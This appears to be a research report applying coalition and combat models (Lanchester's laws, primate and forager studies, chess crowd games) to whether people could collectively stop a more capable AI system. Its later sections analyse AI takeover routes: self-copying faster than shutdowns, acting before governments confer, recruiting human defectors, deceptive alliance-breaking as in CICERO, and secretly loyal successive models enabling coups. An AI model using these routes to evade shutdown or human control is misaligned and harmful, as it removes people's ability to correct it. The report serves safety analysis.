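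People who don't know about a fight can't join it. Suppose twenty individuals would oppose a strong one, but only half of them notice the conflict. The highest strength they can match falls from 20 to 10 under the linear law, and from 400 to 100 under the square law.

Awareness has a similarly large effect on whether a group-wide alliance lasts. In the simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues, two bystanders can build up goodwill only if both notice the same conflict, so their stability condition contains the square of awareness. With the other settings at their defaults, it implies that the group must have at least this many members:

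| Chance of noticing a conflict | Smallest group with lasting equality |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7 |
| 50% | 28 |
| 25% | 112 |
| 10% | 700 |

The formula is least reliable for small groups. People in a group of 700 would probably notice a smaller share of its conflicts than people in a group of seven, so a growing group could lose its equality if awareness fell faster than the added members could make up for.

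Larger brains may not be enough to increase awareness. In Bissonnette and colleagues' comparison of primate species, brain measures didn't predict coalitions. Awareness may depend as much on whether animals can see one another as on their intelligence.

### Inequality among the challengers

In the primate model, *b* determines both the top male's lead over the second male and the inequality among everyone else, which have separate effects. At *b* = 0.6, the second male has 40 per cent of the top male's payoff. If the three males below him also had 40 per cent each, the four challengers together would have 1.6 times the top male's payoff instead of 0.65 times, and they would win even under addition. Converting a threshold in *b* into a strength ratio therefore requires knowing how unequal the challengers are.

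Inequality also makes it harder for challengers to trust one another. In the primate model, a coalition can still be strong enough to win after it stops being self-enforcing, in the sense used in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006). In the group of five, the lower four can beat the top male until *b* reaches 0.48. But once *b* is above 0.46, the second male outweighs the other three challengers combined, so those three might just be replacing one dominant male with another.

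That range is narrow for a group of five. In a group of three, it includes every value of *b* at which the coalition can win, because removing the top male always leaves the third male alone with a stronger male.

### Recruiting helpers

The strong party may be able to persuade some potential challengers to change sides. The table starts with ten potential challengers of strength 1 and gives the highest *s* that those who don't switch can match. The same rule determines each side's strength.

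| Helpers recruited | Challengers remaining | Highest *s* under the linear law | Highest *s* under the square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3.2 |

Under the linear law, each challenger who defects to the strong individual lowers the threshold by 2, because the challengers lose a member and their opponent gains one. Before any defections, the square law favours the challengers much more, but a single defection removes over half of that advantage. Helpers multiply the strong individual's own strength as well as adding theirs, so a rule that gives more weight to numbers also makes recruiting helpers more valuable.

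Some group members may help a challenged male without getting anything from him in return. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that if attackers challenge a male several ranks above them, the males in between also stand to lose and may defend him. They therefore expect a coalition to target the male ranked immediately above its highest-ranking member. All seven rank-changing coalitions they found fit this prediction. They also predict that low-ranking allies will never climb the hierarchy one rank at a time, because the males above them have a strong incentive to form a coalition first.

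### Why hierarchy returned

If Boehm is right that foragers kept one another equal, something must later have weakened this control, because the first civilisations had rulers and social classes. There are at least three explanations, each involving different changes in the conditions for a coalition.

Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that technological and cultural advances made numbers less important than each person's control of weapons, information, food and other resources. In their model, this would increase differences in fighting ability, and the square law would no longer apply.

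The explanation requires a few people to control something that the others can't get, as well as the loss of the square law. Even under the linear law, nineteen challengers of strength 1 can match an opponent of strength 19, who would be far stronger than anyone in the simulated groups of 20. A weapon that anyone can make, such as a spear, would help the challengers instead.

Sagar Pandit, Gauri Pradhan and Carel van Schaik offered another explanation in 2020, when they extended the primate model to social classes. In the new model, the powerful can combine to exploit everyone else if they can seize, tax or trade the resources that others depend on, and if the weak can't easily leave. Stored food and land are suitable resources, but most of nomadic foragers' food is not, because they eat it soon after they get it.

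The model divides the ranking at a point where the people above it have more combined power than the people below it. For example, suppose a group has 20 members, power falls by 10 per cent with each rank, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers. The top six have 53 per cent of the power, so the other fourteen become the bottom class. If power falls by 20 per cent with each rank, the top four have more power than the other sixteen. The bottom class grows as power becomes more unequal, and it always includes at least half of the group because the people above the line are individually stronger.

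This result depends less on the combination rule than the one-half limit does. Under the square law, the upper class in the first example would need eight members instead of six, and a majority would still be below the line.

The bottom class can win only if some members of the upper class join it. In the first example, the sixth-ranking member could decide the outcome. The most powerful people therefore need to give the lowest members of their own class enough to keep them loyal. In this model, even a successful revolution would bring only temporary equality, because a new elite would form. People at the bottom may do better by leaving, refusing to produce food, or relying on resources that are harder to seize.

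In *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010) argue that people sometimes prefer to have a leader. In their model, each member of a group can spend 1 unit on a joint project, and each unit spent produces 2 units that the whole group shares equally. In a group of twenty, a contributor gets back only a tenth of a unit for each unit it spends, so each member would prefer to let the others contribute.

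Members can watch one another and punish anyone who doesn't contribute. But a member who contributes can save effort by not watching others, and mutual control becomes less effective as the group grows. A leader can do the watching instead, in return for a share of the output.

Suppose the leader gives up 0.05 units per round to watch each follower. If nobody would cooperate without a leader and no punishment is necessary, the leader and the followers all benefit when the leader takes between 2.5 and 50 per cent of the output. Competition determines the leader's share within this range. If several equally capable people want to lead, they undercut one another until the leader does no better than the followers. With twenty followers, the leader then takes just under 5 per cent of the output, and everyone gains about 0.9 units per round.

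If nobody else could lead, the leader could take almost half of the output and keep about 19 units per round, leaving the followers with almost nothing. The leader could also take more if followers would lose something by revolting. If replacing the leader meant a loss to each follower equivalent to 0.3 units per round, the leader could raise its own gain from 0.9 to almost 7. Leadership that people accepted voluntarily could thus become exploitative without anyone becoming physically stronger.

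### Evidence that could separate the explanations

| | Unequal control of weapons and resources | Alliances of the powerful | Leaders who solve problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should appear before hierarchy | Weapons or other advantages that only a few people control | Resources that people can store or seize, and obstacles to leaving | Tasks that require many people to cooperate |
| How followers should fare | Worse than in equal groups | Worse than in equal groups | Better than in leaderless groups with the same task |
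| What should restore equality | Wider access to the same advantages | Easier exit, or resources that are harder to seize | An end to the task, or a return to smaller groups |

Whale hunting offers some of the best evidence for the third explanation. Hooper and colleagues describe how Inuit crews of seven to ten men in northern Alaska hunted bowhead whales under a formal leader, who also managed the sharing of the meat. Leadership was much weaker among the nearby Mackenzie Inuit, who hunted much smaller beluga whales from one-man kayaks and each kept the animals they speared. In Lamalera, Indonesia, managers organise sperm whale hunts but not smaller-scale fishing. These comparisons show that leadership can depend on the task, but not that leadership leads to a ruling class.

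Hooper and colleagues also report that formal war leaders are much more common in farming societies than in foraging ones. In a standard sample of the world's cultures, 7 per cent of foraging societies had formal leaders in war and 74 per cent had informal ones. Among societies practising horticulture or shifting cultivation, 55 per cent had formal leaders and 35 per cent had informal ones. War requires cooperation, but it may also give leaders weapons, captured goods and armed supporters, so this pattern fits all three explanations.

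Large irrigation systems were once a popular explanation for early despotic states, because building and maintaining them seemed to require central management. However, the anthropologist Timothy Earle found that people could often build such systems gradually, and households could maintain them without a central manager. Only defence, water allocation and dispute settlement seemed to require a powerful leader. Hooper and colleagues warn that even then, a link between conflict and hierarchy doesn't show that people wanted a leader, because the powerful may just have been asserting themselves as competition increased.

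The most useful comparison for the explanation based on alliances of the powerful separates food storage from farming. Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik observe that some settled foragers store large amounts of food, while simple horticulturalists often leave their crops in the ground until they need them. They report that classes are absent among these horticulturalists and among mobile foragers, but common in societies that store food. This supports storage over farming as the cause of classes, but societies that store food also tend to be larger and more settled. Researchers would need to compare groups of similar size and find out whether storage came before classes.

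Hooper and colleagues explain why the causes of hierarchy are hard to separate. Uneven farmland, for example, may help the powerful exploit others, but it may also lead to wars in which people want a leader. A ruler who collects tribute has a reason to organise work well, and a useful leader can take more than the service is worth. Counting how often hierarchy occurs with war, storage or large projects therefore isn't enough to separate the causes.

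Living societies may provide better evidence. Hooper and colleagues have the impression, from working with the Tsimane', who forage and farm in Bolivia, that the role of village chief developed over about three decades, mainly because villages had to deal with merchants, loggers and government offices. If the chiefs' share stays small while villagers can easily replace them, that would support the leadership model. If it rises when families can no longer leave, even though the chiefs' work hasn't changed, exploitation would be a better explanation.

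## What changes when the stronger party is an AI system

Most of the models assume that the stronger party is a single individual that has a body, thinks about as fast as its opponents and can't copy itself. A highly capable AI system might not meet any of these assumptions.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sorts AI systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. Moderate-power systems span the wide range in between, and they have some chance of escaping human control but take a serious risk by trying. Coalition models are most useful in this middle range, because outside it one side would reliably win.

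The models also represent strength as a single number. Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* distinguishes dominance (making others back down), bargaining power (getting others to give you things in trade) and the ability to get what you want. In 1774 the farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his family from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, while the king of France, who had far more of the first two kinds of power, died of smallpox. Skill at solving one problem doesn't convert into skill at solving another, so a single number can't measure the third kind of power.

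An AI system might be far better than people at breaking into computers but unable to carry a box. Its strength ratio, *s*, would then depend on the kind of conflict, and each side would try to fight where it had the advantage. Either side could also use one kind of advantage to gain another. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gave the example of using money to buy a gun, or a gun to take money.

### Copies as a rival coalition

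Unlike a baboon, an AI system can copy itself before a fight if it has enough computers. If every copy is as strong as the original, *k* copies can hold off about *k* times as many challengers under either of Lanchester's laws. One system with a strength of 10 loses to 11 challengers under the linear law and to 4 under the square law. Five copies lose to 51 challengers under the linear law and to 16 under the square law. The square law therefore favours people only while they far outnumber the copies.

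People can't assume that they will outnumber the copies of an AI system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. That level of efficiency is very uncertain, and most copies would presumably have other work to do.

Copies of an AI system may cooperate more easily than people. Esteban and Sákovics found that an alliance leaves its members worse off unless their interests are identical. Copies with the same goal could be an exception. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker, so their model treats "AIs" as one player.

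AI systems with different goals might also be able to cooperate. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans cannot. Allies that could bind themselves to share what they win would have less reason to distrust each other.

Identical programs can still have different interests. Copies that all want a particular disease cured share a goal, but copies that each want to keep themselves running become rivals when computers are scarce. Copies also receive different information and instructions, which could lead them to disagree about what to do even when they share a goal.

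### Chips, electricity and operators

Lanchester's equations treat each loss as permanent, but deleting one copy of an AI system may achieve little if the other copies can replace it. If people shut down 10 copies a day and the system starts 12, the number running grows by two a day for as long as this continues. The outcome then depends on how fast each side can act as well as on how strong it is.

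But copies need chips, electricity and buildings, and for now they need people to maintain all of these. People could cut off these resources instead of hunting for every copy, although they might lose a lot by doing so. Salib and Goldstein cite an analysis in which the research organisation RAND argues that countering a rogue AI might require shutting down the global internet. A coalition could be strong enough to do this and still decide that it would lose too much.

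How much power people get from the system's dependence on them also varies with how many suppliers it has. If only one company can make the chips it needs, that company is a veto player and can stop the system alone. If any one of ten data-centre operators would be enough to keep it running, all ten must refuse in order to stop it. Even if each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 35 per cent. Robots that could run power stations and repair computers would weaken this check further.

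People start out already organised, an advantage that the challengers in most of the models lack. Salib and Goldstein expect courts, police and even armed forces to support a company that wants to shut down its own AI system. They also point out that the company benefits from replacing a faulty system, while other people bear most of the risk that the system will retaliate. A company might therefore start a conflict that the rest of the coalition would rather have avoided or prepared for.

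### Acting before people can confer

Forethought expects advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. If governments needed a week to agree on a response, such a system would have the equivalent of seven months to seven years to prepare for it.

Speed matters because a strong fighter does much better against challengers who arrive separately. By the earlier calculation, a fighter needs a strength above 55 to beat ten challengers at once, but only 30 if they come in two groups of five. A fast AI system might deal with some of its opponents before the others agreed to join.

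People could decide in advance who may shut a system down and under what conditions. They would then have less to discuss in an emergency, but a system that knew the conditions could try to avoid triggering them.

An AI system might also recruit some of its potential challengers. In the version of the square law that multiplies a side's total strength by its numbers, if one of ten challengers joins the AI system, the highest strength of the system that the other nine can match falls from 100 to 39.5. Salib and Goldstein describe CICERO, an AI system that played the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by persuading people to form alliances that it later broke. Diplomacy rewards betrayal and its players know this, so CICERO's success is limited evidence about politics. Outside the game, an AI system could also recruit people without deceiving them, by offering money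 or useful work.

### Rulers who no longer need followers

The strong party could also be a person who controls AI systems. Forethought points out that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one person could do all of this work, that check would disappear. Strikes would lose much of their force, and after a coup the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

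Suppose a ruler has 60 armed supporters and faces 50 armed opponents, all equally strong, and that strengths add. If six supporters change sides, the ruler loses, 54 against 56. Now suppose the ruler gradually replaces supporters with equally strong machines that never defect. Six defections would still be enough, but once only ten human supporters remain, six is more than half of them. Once only five remain, the opponents can't win even if all five join them.

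In this example the check lasts until the ruler has replaced almost everyone, but real coups may require less. Forethought notes that some have succeeded with a few battalions because other forces didn't intervene. In the model of social classes, the most powerful people must also keep the lowest members of their own class loyal, but a ruler with an AI army could stop paying them.

This danger doesn't depend on AI systems having goals of their own. A system that reliably obeyed one person would be especially useful for a coup. Forethought expects pressure to make military and government systems follow the law instead, but worries that leaders could override this in a crisis. It recommends that militaries buy AI systems from several independent providers, and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. A would-be dictator would then need several parties to cooperate, as before.

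That safeguard works only if the systems are independent. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company might secretly make one generation of systems loyal to himself and order it to build the same loyalty into the next. Several systems that appear separate could then share the same loyalty.

### Would AI systems unite against people?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI systems may become powerful, but he doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He rejects the comparison between people facing AI and horses facing humans, because horses coordinate much worse than humans do. Horses also didn't build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human began by serving a particular horse.

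A critic replied with a story about Atlantis, an island that Europeans discover in 1500, when its technology is at the level of ancient Greece. Its laws forbid the inhabitants to learn European languages or understand European ideas. This ban represents the possibility that people will be unable to keep up with AI research. The Europeans arrive as traders, servants and slaves. By 1800 they outnumber the Atlanteans by 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. The critic finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

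The critic also argued that AIs would eventually coordinate better than people, who probably coordinate far less well than is possible. AIs might read one another's source code to check whether a promise was sincere. Even without such methods, AI conspirators only slightly more capable than humans might succeed, since humans have managed many coups and uprisings.

The story is a good argument that starting out as servants offers little lasting protection. It is a weaker argument for expecting a united coalition, because real European powers often fought one another and made alliances with local people. AI systems that served rival companies or governments might do the same. Each system that sided with people would help them and also leave one fewer system against them. The critic himself thought it might be possible to train AIs not to coordinate, but didn't expect this to happen by default.

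### Competition and human values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more hopeful about a world with many competing AIs. Millidge argues that harsh competition produced human beings, and that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats helped our ancestors cooperate. Competing AIs might develop recognisably similar values for the same reasons, rather than losing every value except the drive to gain resources, as is commonly feared.

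He also draws on frequency-dependent selection, in which a species that becomes very common increases the selection pressure on others to exploit or resist it. He compares this to a group banding together against anyone who is taking over. Similarly, a large population of well-behaved AIs would have strong reasons to stop one that wanted to seize everything.

Millidge lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, and ways to detect cheating. He notes a large gap between being more powerful than any other individual and being more powerful than all the others combined. In the games where strengths add, that gap runs from *s* = 1 to *s* = *n*, and coalitions matter most in that range.

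Critics object that cooperation among rough equals is little evidence of how they would treat someone much weaker. Humans cooperate with one another but have treated other species very badly. A society of AIs could have trust, reputation and alliances without including people in any of them. Another objection is that AIs might abandon their allies as soon as cooperation stopped benefiting them.

Millidge's own account of AI cooperation strengthens the first objection. He thinks AIs might share thoughts directly, or even merge, and so avoid the internal disputes that have limited the size of empires. If so, the competitors that were supposed to restrain one another could become a single party that nobody could restrain. Millidge recognises this possibility and suggests connecting human brains to the AI society, which would require technology far beyond today's.

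### Would law protect people?

A related debate concerns gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AIs take over their roles in society. In one exchange, the more optimistic side argued that law could protect people from stronger AIs as it already protects each person from everyone else. The rest of society could easily rob or kill any one person, but most people don't live in fear of this. People could also live off their property, as retired people do, even if nobody needed their labour.

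The other side asked why AIs would obey such laws, since chimpanzees could never have made a law that kept humans out of their forests. AIs might also invest better than people and eventually own nearly everything. For example, suppose people start with 90 per cent of all capital. If their capital grows by 3 per cent a year after spending and the AIs' grows by 8 per cent, the AIs will own half after about 46 years, without breaking any law.

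Existing law protects a weak person partly because nearly everyone else is also weak alone. If a majority could rob one person at will, its own members might be next. AIs might respect people's property for the same reason if they relied on the same laws to protect themselves from each other. But they would lose this reason if they could easily agree on rules that protected AIs but not people.

### A game of attack and restraint

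Salib and Goldstein use game theory to ask what law could do. In their basic game, people and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. Attacks by people include shutting a system down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while an attack by AIs is anything that could stop people from pursuing their goals. Each side has reason to make the effects of its attack permanent, because a survivor might strike back.

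| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Suppose people and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. If the other side attacks, attacking is worth 1,000 and ignoring is worth nothing. If the other side ignores, attacking is worth 5,000 and ignoring is worth 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had ignored. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it would remain one if the numbers changed but their order stayed the same. Threatening to punish AIs for attacking doesn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down.

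The strength ratio doesn't appear in the game, but it affects the payoffs. Setting the AI's payoff for attacking at 5,000 means assuming that striking first usually works. If a human coalition were likely to survive and retaliate, an AI attack might be worth less than 3,000, and AIs would do better to leave peaceful people alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

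They first consider giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. People could still make AIs work for them, and the AIs would choose whether to obey:

| | People exploit | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| **AIs obey** | AIs 1,500, people 3,500 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the AIs do, people do better by exploiting them, and AIs that expect exploitation do better by obeying. This only narrowly avoids war. If obedience were worth 900 to the AIs instead of 1,500, they would attack. People would also be less safe if they became kinder, because AIs that expected to be ignored would attack. People can't credibly promise to keep honouring these rights as AIs become more capable.

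Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Nobody could enforce a contract against destroying humanity, because no human would be left to sue. But people and AIs could make many small trades that benefited both, and by attacking, AIs would lose the gains from all future trade.

To illustrate with numbers that are not from their article, suppose that trade adds *V* to each side's payoff in the first game if neither attacks. Once *V* is above 2,000, a side does worse by attacking a peaceful partner than by staying peaceful. But a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so war remains possible. When *V* is 3,000, each side prefers peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to be peaceful. When *V* is 11,000, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. Trade therefore reduces the trust that peace requires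 but does not remove the need for it.

This depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AIs were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The AI gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI trades 5 designs for each repair. The argument is weaker if AIs can cheaply build more machines to do the repairs, or if they could make better use of the land and energy that people need to live.

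### Why the two sides might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be some division of resources that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), uses a standard bargaining model to ask why people and AIs might fail to agree on one. If an AI has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources, each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Any peaceful deal that gives the AI between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both.

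The AI and people may disagree about who would win a war. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent and people put theirs at 60 per cent, the AI expects 56 per cent of the resources from war and people expect 48 per cent. These add up to 104 per cent, so no deal can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a war to learn from.

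A change in power can cause war even if both sides agree about their chances. Suppose they divide one unit of resources now and another later, and a war now would decide who gets both. Again, war destroys 20 per cent. People have a 90 per cent chance of winning now but would have only 10 per cent later.

People can expect 1.44 units if they fight now. If they wait, they can get at most 1.28, made up of the whole first unit and 0.28 of the second, because the AI could expect 0.72 from a later war. They would therefore attack now even if the AI offered them the whole first unit, because it can't credibly promise to be generous once it is stronger. In most of the coalition models *s* stays fixed, but here the expectation that *s* will rise is enough to start a war.

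For the same reason, Goldstein doubts that the two sides could easily agree on an off-switch or on limits to self-improvement. Either agreement would change who was likely to win the next dispute.

A war between humans and AIs might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or civilians because each side has something similar to lose. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities or civilians, and that their data centres may be inside human cities. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too.

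Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, and giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could have recognisable borders. Having their own territory could also make AIs stronger, since they would depend less on people for a place to run.

Goldstein also suggests making it harder for AIs to act together. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. The mob loses if it can't coordinate, since nobody wants to be among the first six. In most of the coalition models, people would be the mob, but here the mob is made up of AIs and people want it to fail. Goldstein proposes building AIs with many different designs, so that they think differently and find it hard to cooperate. But AIs on people's side might then find it just as hard to join forces against a dangerous one.

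## How the threshold could be estimated for people and AI

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much stronger than a person an AI system could be before people acting together could no longer stop it. A few formal models address closely related questions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyses an AI that is stronger than humans, wants their resources, and decides whether to trade with them or steal from them. In its model, the worst outcome requires three conditions, one of which is that people can't impose credible sanctions. An estimate of the threshold would help determine whether people could impose them.

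*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) assumes a threshold. It places an AI in a "jungle economy", where anyone can take everything from a weaker individual at no cost and nobody can form a coalition, so an AI even slightly stronger than the strongest human takes everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives thresholds in the capability gap and the risk of catastrophe at which a country does better by pausing its AI development, but the gap is between rival countries, not between people and AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that any negotiated agreement between people and AIs would rely on a balance of power.

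### A simple condition

An estimate needs five quantities:

- the strength ratio, *s*, of one AI instance (a single running copy) to one person, in a given kind of contest
- the number of people, *n*, who would notice the danger and act in time
- the number of AI instances, *m*, acting together
- the exponent, *p*, by which numbers add up
- the cost to each person of taking part

If each person has a strength of 1, *n* people together have a strength of *n*^*p*. This is the linear law when *p* = 1 and the square law when *p* = 2. When *p* is below 1, each extra person adds less than the one before. If AI instances add up in the same way, *m* of them have a strength of *s* × *m*^*p*. People can win if their side is stronger, which means

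*s* < (*n*/*m*)^*p*

The table gives the highest *s* that a million people could match. The figures are this report's own illustration and not a forecast.

| AI instances acting together | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Against a single system, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the limit four times as high, so an error of 0.1 in the exponent matters as much as a fourfold error in measuring the system's strength. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 2 makes the limit a billion times as high. When people greatly outnumber the AI instances, the exponent therefore matters more than a precise measure of capability. The exponent matters less as the two numbers get closer, and it has no effect when they are equal. If the instances outnumber the people, a high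 exponent helps the AI side.

Combined strength may also grow with group size at different rates for people and AI instances. If the exponent is *p* for people and *q* for instances, *n* people can hold off *m* instances as long as each instance is less than *n*^*p*/*m*^*q* times as strong as a person. Suppose a million people face 10,000 instances and *p* is 0.6. If *q* is 0.5, the limit is about 40 times a person's strength. If *q* is 1, the limit is about 0.4 times, so the people lose even to instances that are each half as strong as a person.

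The condition covers only whether people could win. The cost of taking part affects how many of them try. With the ratio form of the contest success function, if people have a chance *P* of winning, one more person raises it by about

*p* × *P* × (1 − *P*)/*n*

If a million people have an even chance of winning and *p* = 1, one more participant raises the chance of victory by one in four million. Someone who would lose $100 by joining would have to value victory at $400 million to join for purely selfish reasons. Most participants would need to care about other people, have a job that requires them to act, or lose almost nothing by acting. A survey of how many people oppose an AI system would therefore greatly overstate *n*.

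### Crowds against chess champions

Lanchester's laws and the battle data concern physical fighting, but a conflict with an AI system might depend much more on planning and problem-solving. Chess provides some evidence about how well weaker minds can combine against a stronger one.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played an online game against more than 50,000 people who chose each move by vote. He won in 62 moves over four months, and said he had never put as much effort into a game. Computer analysis showed that the position was still a draw after move 50, but the crowd made a losing mistake on move 54. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, played a similar game against more than 143,000 people. Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025) mentions predictions that he would win easily, but the game ended in a draw.

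Chess ratings allow a rough estimate of *p*. In the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores on average ten times as many points, so *s* = 10 in the ratio form. A gap of 1,200 points, roughly the gap between a world champion and an ordinary club player, gives *s* = 1,000. If the draw means that Carlsen and the crowd were equally strong, then *n*^*p* = *s*, so *p* = log *s*/log *n*.

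The number of people who really took part is uncertain. According to TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, the crowd cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, so only about 16,000 people voted on an average move. The table gives the exponent for both numbers and for three guesses at how much weaker than Carlsen the typical voter was:

| Rating gap | *s* | *p* if all 143,000 count | *p* if 16,000 count |
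|---|---|---|---|
| 800 points | 100 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 1,200 points | 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 1,600 points | 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

With a gap of 1,200 points, the crowd that played Kasparov would have matched him at *p* = 0.64. He won narrowly, which suggests that *p* was slightly lower. All these figures are below 1, so if chess is a fair guide, the linear law overestimates the strength of large crowds.

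Two games are very little evidence, though, and one nearly went differently. On the fifth move against Carlsen, 35 per cent of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and a better move beat it by only 700 votes. A draw also gives only a rough estimate of the crowd's strength. Carlsen had drawn with another online crowd in 2002, when he was 11.

The crowds also had leaders. Five coaches advised the players against Carlsen. Against Kasparov, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush collected everyone's analysis, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Several grandmasters sent her ideas, and others used chess programs. If Krush was 400 points weaker than Kasparov, the rest of the crowd had to make her side only ten times as strong as she was alone, which would take an exponent of just 0.2. In that case, the quality of the best players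 and how they shared their work mattered more than the crowd's size.

Organisation clearly helped the voters. In 1996 the former world champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of online voters, so the organisers of the Kasparov game appointed young experts to recommend moves and set up a discussion forum. Kasparov later admitted he had read the forum during the game. An AI system might likewise read the discussions of people trying to stop it.

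These games gave the crowds a day or more for each move. In *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving* (Steinbock, Kaplan and colleagues, 2002), 57 students solved sliding-tile puzzles alone or in groups linked by software. The groups took longer and did better only on the hard puzzles. An exponent estimated from a slow game could therefore be much too high for an emergency.

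A better estimate would come from an experiment like the one Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons proposed for ants. Researchers could randomly assign chess players of similar strength to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000, then have each team play a program at various strengths to find the strength that matched the team's. If teams of 10 matched a program with *s* = 4 and teams of 1,000 matched one with *s* = 63, *p* would be 0.6. The same method would work for other contests, such as defending a computer network.

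### Teams of people and teams of AIs

Researchers who study work groups disagree about whether *p* is above or below 1. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014) studied open-source software projects and found that output grew faster than the number of contributors. Its subtitle includes the formula 1 + 1 = 2.5, which would mean an exponent of about 1.3. A later study of 58 projects with over 30,000 developers found instead that output per person fell as teams grew. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) replies to that study. Its title refers to Aristotle's idea that a whole is more than the sum of its parts and to the engineer Ringelmann's finding that people pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too.

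*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews the dispute, including one study in which output grew faster than team size, though the effect weakened once a team had more than ten members. An exponent measured in a small team is therefore not a reliable guide to how a million people would perform. Software output is also a poor substitute for strength in a conflict, because nobody is trying to stop the software team from working.

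It is also hard to calculate a group's strength from that of its members. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes evidence that some groups do consistently better than others across many tasks, and that this general ability isn't strongly correlated with the average or highest intelligence in the group. Testing whole groups would avoid this problem.

For AI, whether a team outperforms a single instance depends heavily on the task. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, compared 180 arrangements of AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs. Teams did much better than single agents on tasks they could divide into parallel parts, but worse on tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

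Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes a team of agents that scored 90 per cent higher than a single agent on a research test and used 3.75 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the score measured strength, the exponent would be about 0.5. In a separate web-search test, Anthropic, which built the system, found that token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The computing power available to an AI system may therefore be a better measure of its size than the number of instances.

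Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum and searched for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, whereas agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals give an exponent of about 1.8, but about half of the team's flaws were outside the parts of the software that the independent agents were told to search. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token, which gives an exponent near 1.

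Agents that depend on one another's work have more trouble. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours writing a computer game. With two older models, the share of changes that made it into the shared program fell steeply as the teams grew. Agents running most newer models avoided the problem by hardly touching one another's files, but those running the newest model shared work and still had a high success rate. So the exponent for AI instances may rise from one generation of models to the next, even if each instance becomes only slightly more capable.

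Copies also tend to make the same choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for their part of the project. Extra copies add less if they all repeat the same mistake. But people who try to divide an AI coalition by exploiting differences of opinion might find few.

### Measuring individual strength

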